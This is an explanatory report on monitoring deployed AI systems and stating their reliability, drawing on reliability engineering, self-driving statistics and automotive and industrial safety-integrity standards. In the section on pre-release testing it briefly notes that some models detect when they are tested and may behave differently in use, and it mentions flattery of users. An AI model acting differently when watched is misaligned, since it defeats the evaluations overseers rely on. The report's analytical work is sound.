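# Continuous monitoring and real-time reliability rating of deployed AI systems

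## What reliability means and how it is stated

Continuous monitoring of an AI system means measuring how the system behaves in use after release. A reliability rating is a published score or grade that sums up those measurements for one named version and one kind of use. Developers mostly assess AI systems before release, under test conditions they control. Afterwards the users change, the operator edits the documents and tools the system uses, and the supplier may replace the underlying model, so a test result can go out of date even though the product keeps its name. Proposals for continuous rating are meant to keep assessments current. Most of their terms come from reliability engineering, the discipline that estimates how often aircraft parts, power supplies and software fail, and have narrower meanings there than in ordinary speech.

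T-Tech runs a customer-service assistant, built on a language model, that answers questions about its referral programme. The company would accept the assistant only if human reviewers found critical errors in fewer than 5% of the conversation segments they read. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 segments. The assistant passed and now handles live requests.

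If T-Tech advertised its assistant as "98% reliable", the claim would be unclear because the figure depends on what counts as a failure. Counting only critical errors, the figure from the trial would be 99.3%. Reviewers found some kind of error in 9.3% of trial interactions, which gives about 91%. After launch they recorded errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, which gives 88%, though the mix of requests may have differed. The assistant closed 80.8% of trial conversations without a human operator, but customers made contact again within 48 hours in 28.9% of cases. The service had no operational incidents in about five weeks of monitoring, so a figure based only on those incidents would be 100%.

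A similar spread appears outside T-Tech. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) tested assistants on simulated bank-card conversations. One configuration failed 0.4% of the time at gathering the customer's details and 35.2% of the time on a criterion for retrieving information. Results also depend on the choice of test cases. *SenWorld* (2026) describes a smartphone assistant that answered 709 of 717 generated cases correctly (98.9%). The assistant had already passed a benchmark of real users' requests, which had caught none of the eight defects exposed by the generated cases.

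### The engineering definition

*What is Reliability?* (Adams, 2024), a set of training slides from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function without failure for a given time under given conditions. The reliability function R(t) is the probability that the first failure comes after time t. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, also defines F(t) as the share of units that have failed by time t, so R(t) = 1 − F(t).

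Adams gives an example of twenty identical items that lasted between 45 and 1,763 hours, with an average of 744. A curve fitted to those lifetimes gives R(500) = 0.647, meaning that a new item has about a 65% chance of running for more than 500 hours. More than a third should fail before then despite the longer average life, so average life is a poor substitute for R(t).

The failure rate, h(t), is the rate at which units still working at time t fail. It equals f(t) / R(t), where f(t) is the failure density and R(t) is the probability of surviving to time t. When the failure rate is a constant λ, R(t) = e^(−λt). At one failure per thousand hours, an item still has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand hours. A failure rate is therefore not a failure probability, and Adams warns against using one in place of the other.

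In NIST's strict usage, "failure rate" applies only to items that fail once and leave the population. For systems that go back to work after a failure, such as a chatbot that gives a wrong answer and then serves the next customer, NIST uses the rate of occurrence of failures. This is the slope of the expected value of N(t), the number of failures up to time t. In looser usage, both measures are called failure rates.

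Clock time suits a jet engine, but Adams counts actuations for landing gear, and an assistant that acts only when someone asks is more like landing gear. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) defines reliability, R(n, π), as the probability of no failure over the next n tasks, where π describes how often each kind of task occurs. If every task fails independently with probability p, then R = (1 − p)^n. If "98% reliable" means a 2% chance of failure per conversation, the chance of no failures is 82% over ten conversations and 36% over fifty.

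Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the failures always hit the same 2% of customers, perhaps those with an unusual account type, the average would still be 98%, but everyone else would never see a failure.

*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes using mean time to failure and mean time between failures for AI systems as well. For an assistant, these measures would need care because they depend on how heavily it is used. An assistant with a 2% chance of failure per conversation fails every 72 minutes on average if it has a thousand conversations a day, and every five days if it has ten.

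### Failure, envelope, profile and exposure

A failure is an output or action that breaks a definition of unacceptable behaviour fixed in advance. Someone has to choose that definition, even for simple machines. Adams asks whether a photocopier has failed if it will not power up, is out of toner, does not do colour, or is being used by someone else. The answer depends on what the user needs the photocopier for. NIST leaves the choice of definition to the reliability engineer and the customer. The choice is much harder for systems that output free text.

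Software reliability is stated as a probability, even though software does not wear out and a frozen, deterministic program with a flaw fails on the same input in the same state every time. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains that probability is needed because nobody knows all the inputs that trigger failures or which inputs will arrive next. Language models also add randomness of their own.

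So reliability depends on use. The operational envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and circumstances that a claim covers. The operational profile adds how often each kind of input occurs within it. In the simplest case, where each input either always fails or never does, the probability of failure on the next request is a weighted sum:

P(failure) = Σ P(x) × O(x)

Here P(x) is the frequency of input x in actual use, and O(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. If the output varies from run to run, O(x) is instead the probability that the system fails on x.

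The weights can matter more than anything else in the sum. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who sent nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see about 87% correct answers, or about 59% if the mix were reversed.

A count of bugs does not show how often a system will fail. Zhao describes a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

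Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, measured in units such as miles, answers, tool calls or task-hours. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, show its effect with self-driving test cars on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The events counted are disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
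|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with 98,000 for Zoox. Failure counts can't be used to compare systems without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Even a rate per mile can mislead if failure is poorly defined. A disengagement is not a crash, and counting disengagements misses dangerous driving in which no human took over. Databases of AI incidents don't record how much the systems were used, so Pan and colleagues use the incident reports to classify causes but not to compute rates.

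### What a complete claim contains

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operational envelope and documented evidence. The evidence applies only while the conditions under which it was gathered stay materially the same. If the operator changes the model, the prompt, the document collection or the tools, someone has to retest whatever the change affects.

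T-Tech's figures can support a modest claim that meets these conditions. The failure is a critical error under a written rubric, with at least three of five assessors agreeing on the category. The envelope is referral questions, in one language, at one company, put to an assistant that can look up records but cannot change an account. The evidence is a random sample of 722 segments from an eight-day trial, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 1.6% for the critical-error rate. Someone could fairly say that at least 98% of segments in that trial's traffic were free of critical errors. That is probably the best defence of "98% reliable" the data allow, and it is a much narrower claim than the slogan. Stoianov and colleagues say that their results do not establish robustness over the long term, as customers' requests, product rules and back-end systems change.

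A reliability claim should include its confidence interval. Adams's model of a full reliability statement is that a car's catalytic converter will work without failure for 80,000 miles or eight years, under specified driving and with preventive maintenance, "with 0.9999 probability and 95% confidence". The probability describes the converter, and the confidence level describes the strength of the evidence about it. Zhao applies the idea to an invented billing assistant, which is accepted only if the upper 95% confidence bound on serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. Testing yields an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so there is not yet enough evidence to accept the assistant, although it may well be good enough.

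### Properties that come apart from reliability

Capability is what a system can do, usually measured by an average score on chosen tasks. T-Tech compared its assistant, a specially trained model with 27 billion parameters, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a stronger general-purpose model. A grading model flagged unsupported or rule-breaking statements in 17.5% of GPT-5.5's answers and 8.6% of T-Tech's. But GPT-5.5 addressed what the customer needed in 86.0% of cases, compared with 71.5% for T-Tech's assistant. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on whether failure means making such a statement or missing the customer's need.

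Availability, or uptime, is the probability that a system is up and working when someone wants it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), separates monitoring service levels from checking whether a system still works as intended. The distinction mattered in T-Tech's first weeks, when the servers stayed within their time limits while reviewers were finding errors in 12% of consultations.

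Safety is about harm, so an assistant that often gives irrelevant but harmless advice is unreliable without being dangerous. Reviewers marked 6.6% of the T-Tech assistant's trial interactions for advice unrelated to the customer's needs. A system that very rarely fails can still be dangerous if the rare failure is catastrophic.

Measured reliability can miss security flaws because attackers choose their inputs deliberately. For example, an assistant might serve ordinary customers almost perfectly but reveal account details in response to one odd string of words. That string has a weight near zero in the operational profile, so it hardly changes measured reliability, but an attacker who learns of it will use it every time.

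### The model and the system around it

Rankings usually name a model, but customers use a whole system built around it. According to Zhao, the configuration being assessed includes the model's weights, its standing instructions (the system prompt), document retrieval, filters and request routing. The people who check or act on the output are also part of the working system.

Changing one of these parts can change the failure rate a lot. The grader flagged 68.6% of the answers from T-Tech's base model before any special training. Rewriting the instructions and tool descriptions reduced that to 58.6% without changing the model's weights.

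Failures can also arise between parts that each seem to work. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong. An accuracy score for the model's answers would not measure how often this happens. The score can also understate the system's reliability, since a careful technician who checks the procedure's date makes the system more reliable than the model alone.

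### Three time scales behind "real-time"

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement after a system goes into use, "potentially 'continuous'". This definition does not specify how often to measure, and people who ask for real-time reliability may want quite different things.

One kind of reliability statement is a judgement on each answer as the system produces it. T-Tech's assistant drafts a reply, checks the draft against the records it has retrieved and the company's response rules, and then sends a final version. A check like this can stop a bad answer, but it does not by itself measure how often bad answers get through.

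Measuring a failure rate requires counting failures over a day or a week, across enough conversations to give a steady figure. T-Tech's reviewers read about 700 consultations on a typical day of review. If 12% contained an error of any kind, they would find around 85 a day, enough for a fairly steady daily rate. If 0.7% contained a critical error, they would find about five, and chance alone could make it two one day and eight the next. A daily rating of minor errors is therefore feasible, but a daily rating of serious failures would mostly be noise, so the operator would need to measure them over a longer period or review far more conversations.

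The remaining time scale is the life of a version. T-Tech compared candidate models in a nine-day trial on live traffic, then ran the winner against its old bot for eight days. With each new version, evaluators have to judge how much of the earlier evidence still applies. Zhao suggests light monitoring between fuller acceptance tests, with a fuller test after any material change. Deciding which changes are material takes judgement. For example, T-Tech's knowledge base grew from about 34,000 tokens (word fragments) to 47,000 during development, and it will need another edit when the bonus rules next change, even though the underlying model will stay the same.

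## Why testing before release does not settle reliability in use

The case for assessing AI systems continuously rests on four premises: test inputs differ from those a system receives in use; the system and its surroundings change after release; some failures are too rare for any practical test to reveal; and monitoring can find failures soon enough for someone to act. The premises support different conclusions, so each needs checking. If change were the only problem, a developer could rerun the old tests after every update. If monitoring is too slow, it records harm but prevents little of it.

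### Test inputs differ from real ones

Predicting reliability from test results is extrapolation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say it works only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in operational use. When they wrote, nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

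The reliability of a general-purpose AI model is harder to establish before release because one model serves very different users. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of a model that teachers use to plan lessons and software developers use for their own work.

Recent evidence supports the view that testing before release does not settle how reliable an AI system will be in use, but it gives little indication of the size of the gap. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025. They conclude that even very thorough testing does not always predict how models perform in the field. Their examples include invented facts, flattery of users and security exploits. T-Tech's error rate rose by about 30% after launch, though the mix of requests may have changed. Its trial used live traffic, so the gap may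 well be larger for a system tested only in a laboratory. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

This premise is the easiest of the four to weaken. A company with existing customers can test a new system on a random sample of their requests, as T-Tech did. A company launching a new kind of product has no such requests to sample and has to guess what people will ask.

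### The system and its surroundings change

A company that builds on a cloud provider's model does not control when the model changes. In their paper *AI Assurance*, Thoughtworks consultants Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn that a provider's update can silently alter behaviour across every prompt in an application. They argue from professional experience and do not measure how often this happens, though there are documented cases of services getting worse. Vadlamani and colleagues note that users also change, adapting to a system's outputs and finding uses that its developers did not intend, as happened with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released in 2016.

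Repairing a program also changes it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much less reliable a bad fix could make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much evidence from past operation still applies after conditions change. In a mild case, a self-driving car has operated in a city through the winter and will now operate there in summer with the same software. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter and, for each season, 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The aim is to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

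Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios without failure, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence in the claim from 84.4% to 89.9%. More winter driving would add little, because the assessor would still be unsure whether winter evidence applies to summer. These figures depend on the chosen assumptions, but the case is favourable because only the season changes and the assessor expects an improvement. Someone who replaces the language model inside an assistant would usually have weaker grounds for reusing old results.

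Good evidence supports the premise that testing before release does not settle reliability in use, but by itself this justifies only retesting after each known change, not continuous measurement. An operator that runs its own model can freeze the version and retest whenever it edits something. Continuous measurement is for detecting changes that nobody announces, such as a provider's silent update or a gradual shift in what customers ask.

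### Rare failures and the 3/p rule

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is, as before, (1 − p)^n. To show that the failure rate is below p, a tester can choose n large enough that a system with a failure rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. After 3/p trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. 99% confidence requires 4.6/p such trials.

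For a failure rate of 1%, the rule requires 300 trials without a failure, which almost any company can run. For a rate of one in a million, it requires at least three million answers, all correct. If one answer is wrong, the tester needs about 4.7 million answers in total to support the same claim. Even a system that fails once in two million answers, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through three million without a failure.

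In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

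Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on that measure. Testing before release can therefore establish reliability for common kinds of error, but not for deaths.

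Aviation has even stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait over a million years on average to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems.

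Testing before release does not settle reliability even when programmers fix the bugs they find. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would require running the program for about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Its average time to failure grew by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing each one improves reliability less.

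Littlewood and Strigini also give a result for an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program. If the program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without a failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running for a thousand more. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure to expect an even chance of a billion more.

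These figures are based only on the record of failures. Developers have other evidence, such as careful design and a history of successful projects, but this evidence is also uncertain. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a development method that has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, with nothing else known about it, has an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of succeeding on the next one.

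Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much such doubts matter. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a system's chance of an accident is at most one in a billion per use. If they are wrong, it could be as high as one in a thousand. Then the most they can say about the next use is:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This upper bound is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Claiming one in a trillion would barely lower it. The numbers are illustrative, but this problem is hard to avoid for any system with a very low claimed failure rate, which is a good reason to watch new systems closely even after excellent testing.

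The 3/p rule assumes, among other things, that trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of one question do not count as a thousand independent trials, since the system may get them all right for the same reason. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when independence is in doubt, a very long run without failures can eventually reduce confidence in the claimed failure rate, because it may be a sign that the tests are repeating one another. This does not happen if there is a real chance that the software contains no faults, which is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system but much less so for a language model.

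The rule also assumes that nothing changes while the miles are being counted. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini, who considers the RAND conclusion right but notes that the calculation treats the car and the way people use it as fixed. A developer that updates its software every month never accumulates 12.5 years of driving on one version.

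### Large AI services run short of grading

An aircraft maker can't accumulate 10 billion flight hours, but a large AI service that gives ten million answers a day reaches three million in about seven hours. The premise that some failures are too rare to measure with a practical amount of testing therefore needs restating for such services. They produce enough answers, but they have no one to identify which ones were wrong.

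The 3/p rule counts only trials whose results have been checked. A car company can count deaths without inspecting every mile driven because a fatal crash is hard to overlook, but a wrong answer about a bonus payment looks right until somebody checks it. At their usual pace, T-Tech's reviewers would need almost twelve years to read three million consultations.

Butler and Finelli noted that a tester has to decide whether each output is correct, which often makes a test slower than real operation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the limit had become how far engineers could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", meaning whatever decides if an output is right. Using another AI model as the oracle saves labour but adds grading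 errors of its own.

For some decisions, the right answer is never observed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it allows the manoeuvre, later sensor data show whether that was safe. If it brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have been unnecessary, and an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The same problem arises when a customer-service assistant passes a customer to a human operator, because the records don't show whether the assistant would have answered correctly.

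The level of detail in the records also matters. A log may record that the car's monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. Salako and Muhammad find that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. A daily count of "errors" from an AI service has the same problem if it mixes clumsy wording with false medical advice.

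The 3/p rule also applies to continuous monitoring, so an operator needs as many graded answers after release as a tester needed before it. After release, customers' use of the system provides the cases to grade for free, but customers also bear the consequences of its failures.

### Whether monitoring comes too late

Monitoring detects a failure after it has happened. The number of failures that happen before anyone notices depends mostly on how much of the output is checked. If reviewers check a random 1% of answers and recognise every failure they see, about a hundred failures will have occurred, on average, by the time they find one. This average is the same for common and rare failures, but rare ones take longer to find. A service that gives ten million answers a day and fails once in a million would reach a hundred failures in ten days.

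Badagi and colleagues warn that a system can give subtly wrong answers to thousands of users before monitoring catches it. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that corrections to a system in use have to be made quickly, which rules out fully retraining the model.

Learning from failures after release is tolerable in many cases, where the failures are fairly frequent, easy to recognise and cheap to fix. If an assistant misstates a referral bonus to a hundred customers, the company can pay them what it promised and correct the text. But this approach doesn't work for harms that can't be undone. If the first failure kills someone or publishes private records, the operator learns something but the victim doesn't benefit. And if a failure is catastrophic for everyone, there may be no later chance to apply the lesson.

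Critics can also object that continuous assessment gives companies an excuse to release products early and let the public find the faults. Vadlamani and colleagues do describe a race in which AI companies put quick deployment ahead of careful evaluation. But delay can also lead to deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) presents the argument that self-driving cars released early might match human drivers sooner and save more lives. It also warns that a crash caused by immature technology could produce a backlash strong enough to stop the industry. The arguments for and against early release both depend on how bad the early failures are and who is exposed to them, so their strength may differ between a homework helper and a system that prescribes drugs.

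### Staged release and confidence from past operation

The usual answer to these objections is staged release. An operator starts with a few users or vehicles, watches them closely, and expands only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm that can occur before the operator notices a problem, but it is hard to know how fast to expand.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a method for estimating how likely a car is to get through the next period without a mishap, rather than whether it is safe enough for its whole life. The operator needs to know the amount of mishap-free use so far and the prior confidence, which is the probability, judged from testing and design evidence, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap.

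From these the method calculates a "confidence horizon", the amount of further use for which the chance of a mishap stays below a chosen limit. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic about systems that have a fault. A very dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one will probably survive the next period too, so the worst case is a system between the two that is likely to fail soon but has got this far by luck. With prior confidence of 90% and a next period five times as long as the past one, the worst-case system has about a 31% chance of failing in the past period and an 84% chance in the next. Even allowing for that case, the overall chance of no mishap in the next period is 94%.

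The table shows the horizon over which an operator can be 95% confident of no mishap. The last column is for a fleet of constant size that has run for 60 days without a mishap.

| Prior confidence | Further use, as a multiple of past use | After two clean months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 12 days |
| 75% | 0.6 | 36 days |
| 82% | 1 | 2 months |
| 88% | 2 | 4 months |
| 92% | 5 | 10 months |

These figures are a partial answer to the objection that monitoring excuses early release. Prior confidence has to come from work done before release. A company that skipped that work and could honestly claim only 50% confidence could justify running its system for another 12 days, while one with 92% confidence could justify ten months. A company in a hurry may still overstate its confidence, and the mathematics does not prevent that.

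Growth shortens the horizon. If a fleet expands at a steady rate, it reaches five times its past use in only about 1.45 times the past calendar time, so a year without failures justifies confidence in roughly another year and a half. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an operator runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The horizon would have been ten years with five vehicles, but the expansion cuts it to about ten months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and then ten a month, the horizon never falls below 15 months. A chatbot company that goes from a thousand test users to a million customers overnight would reach its horizon almost at once.

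Safe operation also reduces the early doubt about whether a safety claim is right, but slowly. In the 2024 paper by Bishop and colleagues, engineers start with 80% confidence that the chance of an accident is at most one in 100,000 per use. Because of the remaining 20% doubt, they need about 1,000 accident-free uses before they can believe even that the chance is at most one in 10,000. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) stresses that operation is reassuring only if it is free of surprises and strictly monitored. Without strict monitoring, a mishap could go undetected and be counted as a success.

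Bishop and colleagues think the method fits vehicles with limited tasks in protected settings, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. They don't expect anyone to be very confident that a car on public roads has zero chance of a mishap, and for such cars they use an approximation that is valid only for a short early period. The operator of a chatbot with a known rate of wrong answers can't claim that it is free of faults, but could still apply the method to one narrow and serious event, such as showing a customer somebody else's account, if there were good reason to think the design prevents it. After changing the model, the operator would need a new argument for counting the earlier use as evidence.

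Staged release makes an irreversible harm less likely in the early stages, but someone still has to accept the risk of the first stage. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that safety does not depend on the software being extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let a plant's designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. T-Tech's assistant has a modest form of this protection because it cannot change customers' accounts.

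## What integrity levels in cars and industrial systems rate

The British limit on claims for reactor software reflects a wider practice in safety engineering. Before engineers build a protective function, they decide how reliable it has to be and record the answer as an integrity level, such as "ASIL D" or "SIL 2". The level is a design requirement, and it does not change with the product's record in use. A buyer who sees it on a data sheet could easily mistake it for the kind of reliability rating that people now want for AI systems.

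### How ISO 26262 assigns a level

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it list the dangerous ways a system could malfunction and give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) does this for ordinary brakes on behalf of the US road-safety regulator.

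They graded each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries or ones the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and here means how often the driving situation occurs, not miles driven or answers given. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and grades how hard it would be for the driver or other people to avoid the harm.

The standard combines the grades in a grid. For hazards graded 1 or higher on every scale, the grid gives the same result as adding the three numbers:

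| S + E + C | Level |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM |
| 7 | A |
| 8 | B |
| 9 | C |
| 10 | D |

QM stands for quality management and means that the manufacturer's normal quality procedures are enough. D brings the strictest requirements.

Suppose a car brakes hard by itself at high speed in heavy traffic. The car behind may hit it fast enough to kill someone, so the severity is S3. Such traffic can easily take up more than a tenth of driving time, so the exposure is E4. The driver can't easily release brakes that a computer is applying, and the driver behind has little time to react, so the controllability is C3. The grades total 10, which gives level D. That level requires the top grade on all three scales, and Becker and colleagues also gave it to unintended deceleration. The same malfunction in a car park would score lower. But engineers have to give each hazard the worst level they find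 in any situation, and Becker and colleagues listed 201 situations.

The level then governs the design work. The team turned the hazard into a safety goal of preventing unintended deceleration under all operating conditions. They derived 198 requirements for the braking system from this goal and seven others. Someone also has to decide how much deceleration counts as a failure, and some manufacturers set a threshold such as 0.2g.

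A deadly hazard can still get a low level if the situation is rare. One malfunction stops the stability control from helping when a driver swerves and brakes hard at high speed. Becker and colleagues rated this case B because drivers seldom make this manoeuvre (3 + 2 + 3 = 8).

*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) gives a more worrying example, in which an adaptive cruise control may not slow the car in time to avoid hitting the one in front on a tightly curved motorway exit, because of the limits of its radar. The severity is S3 and the exposure E2, but the standard's examples treat the loss of a driver aid as easy to control (C0 or C1), so the hazard is rated QM. Van Eikema Hommes questions what evidence supports that controllability grade, since pilots who share control with automation often have trouble. The hazard's final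 level could be higher after engineers assess other situations.

The grades also depend on judgement. Becker and colleagues could not agree whether unintended acceleration at high speed was C2 or C3, a difference that usually changes the rating by a whole level. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) gives example ratings, but only for collision hazards in passenger cars.

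### The bands in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), each covering a range of failure rates. Some safety functions act only when something goes wrong, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. If a function like this is needed no more than about once a year, its level is based on the probability that it fails when needed. If a function is needed more often or runs constantly, its level is based on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

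The bands below come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), which reprints part 7 of the standard's first edition. A poster by the instrument maker PR electronics has the same figures.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
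| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Even SIL 1 is demanding for a function in constant use, as it allows at most one dangerous failure in about 11 years of running. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply ideas from safety engineering to AI agents. They put SIL 4 at a failure probability below one in 100,000, which is the strict end of the per-demand band, but a function qualifies for SIL 4 at any probability below one in 10,000.

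Engineers can work out the integrity level they need from the risk they are prepared to accept. For functions that act on demand, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the permitted failure probability as h / d, where h is the highest tolerable rate of accidents and d is how often the function has to act. If the pressure in a tank rises too high once every ten years and the owner will accept one explosion in 5,000 years, the valve protecting the tank may fail on at most one demand in 500, which calls for SIL 2.

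### A level is fixed before there is anything to measure

Under both standards, engineers set the level by analysing what could go wrong, which they can do before the product exists. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the ASIL as a way to determine how much mitigation each hazard requires. A brake controller has an ASIL D requirement because its failure could easily kill someone. Its makers had to meet the strictest requirements, but it does not necessarily have an excellent record.

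The level also depends on which system the engineers are assessing. Becker and colleagues gave unintended swerving caused by the brakes a B, because the driver could still steer. They note that swerving caused by the steering system might get a higher level.

Suppliers claim that finished products meet a level, which is closer to a rating. But ABB's *SIL Methodology* bases such claims on work that runs from the first hazard assessment through building the equipment, and a new count of failures is not enough to support them. If a hundred brake controllers failed next month, the braking function would still require ASIL D. According to Koopman and Widen, the industry presumes a car is safe once it enters series production. It treats a defect found later as a sign that development or manufacturing went wrong, and may recall the car to fix it.

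### A SIL for a chatbot

A company cannot order a SIL 2 assistant the way an engineer orders a SIL 2 valve, even though error rates seem to convert easily into SIL bands. For example, a chatbot that gets 2% of its answers wrong fails on one demand in fifty, which falls in the SIL 1 band.

But the per-demand bands are meant for functions that rarely have to act. If a plant needs its valve once in ten years and the valve fails 2% of the time, the protection fails about once in 500 years. A chatbot that answers a thousand questions a day with the same failure probability gives 20 wrong answers a day, or 0.83 an hour. A function used this often belongs in the hourly column, where SIL 1 allows less than 0.00001 failures an hour. The chatbot's rate would be about 83,000 times that limit, and still 83 times the limit if only one wrong answer in a thousand were dangerous.

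The two figures also measure different things, because the bands cover failures of a protective function that leave people in danger, while the 2% covers wrong answers, many of them harmless. The valve protects people from a hazard that arises elsewhere, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer may itself be the hazard.

Engineers also get the valve's figure in a different way, by calculating it from random hardware failures. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a training workshop, covers this calculation for a typical protective function, allowing for imperfect tests and for causes that disable several parts at once. For software, the standards rely heavily on how carefully people specify, design and test it. Van Eikema Hommes notes that DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on software, bases these levels on severity alone and does not accept software reliability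 figures as a basis for them. A language model's developers can't point to a detailed specification and show that each part of the model implements it, so they would struggle to provide the usual evidence for any SIL.

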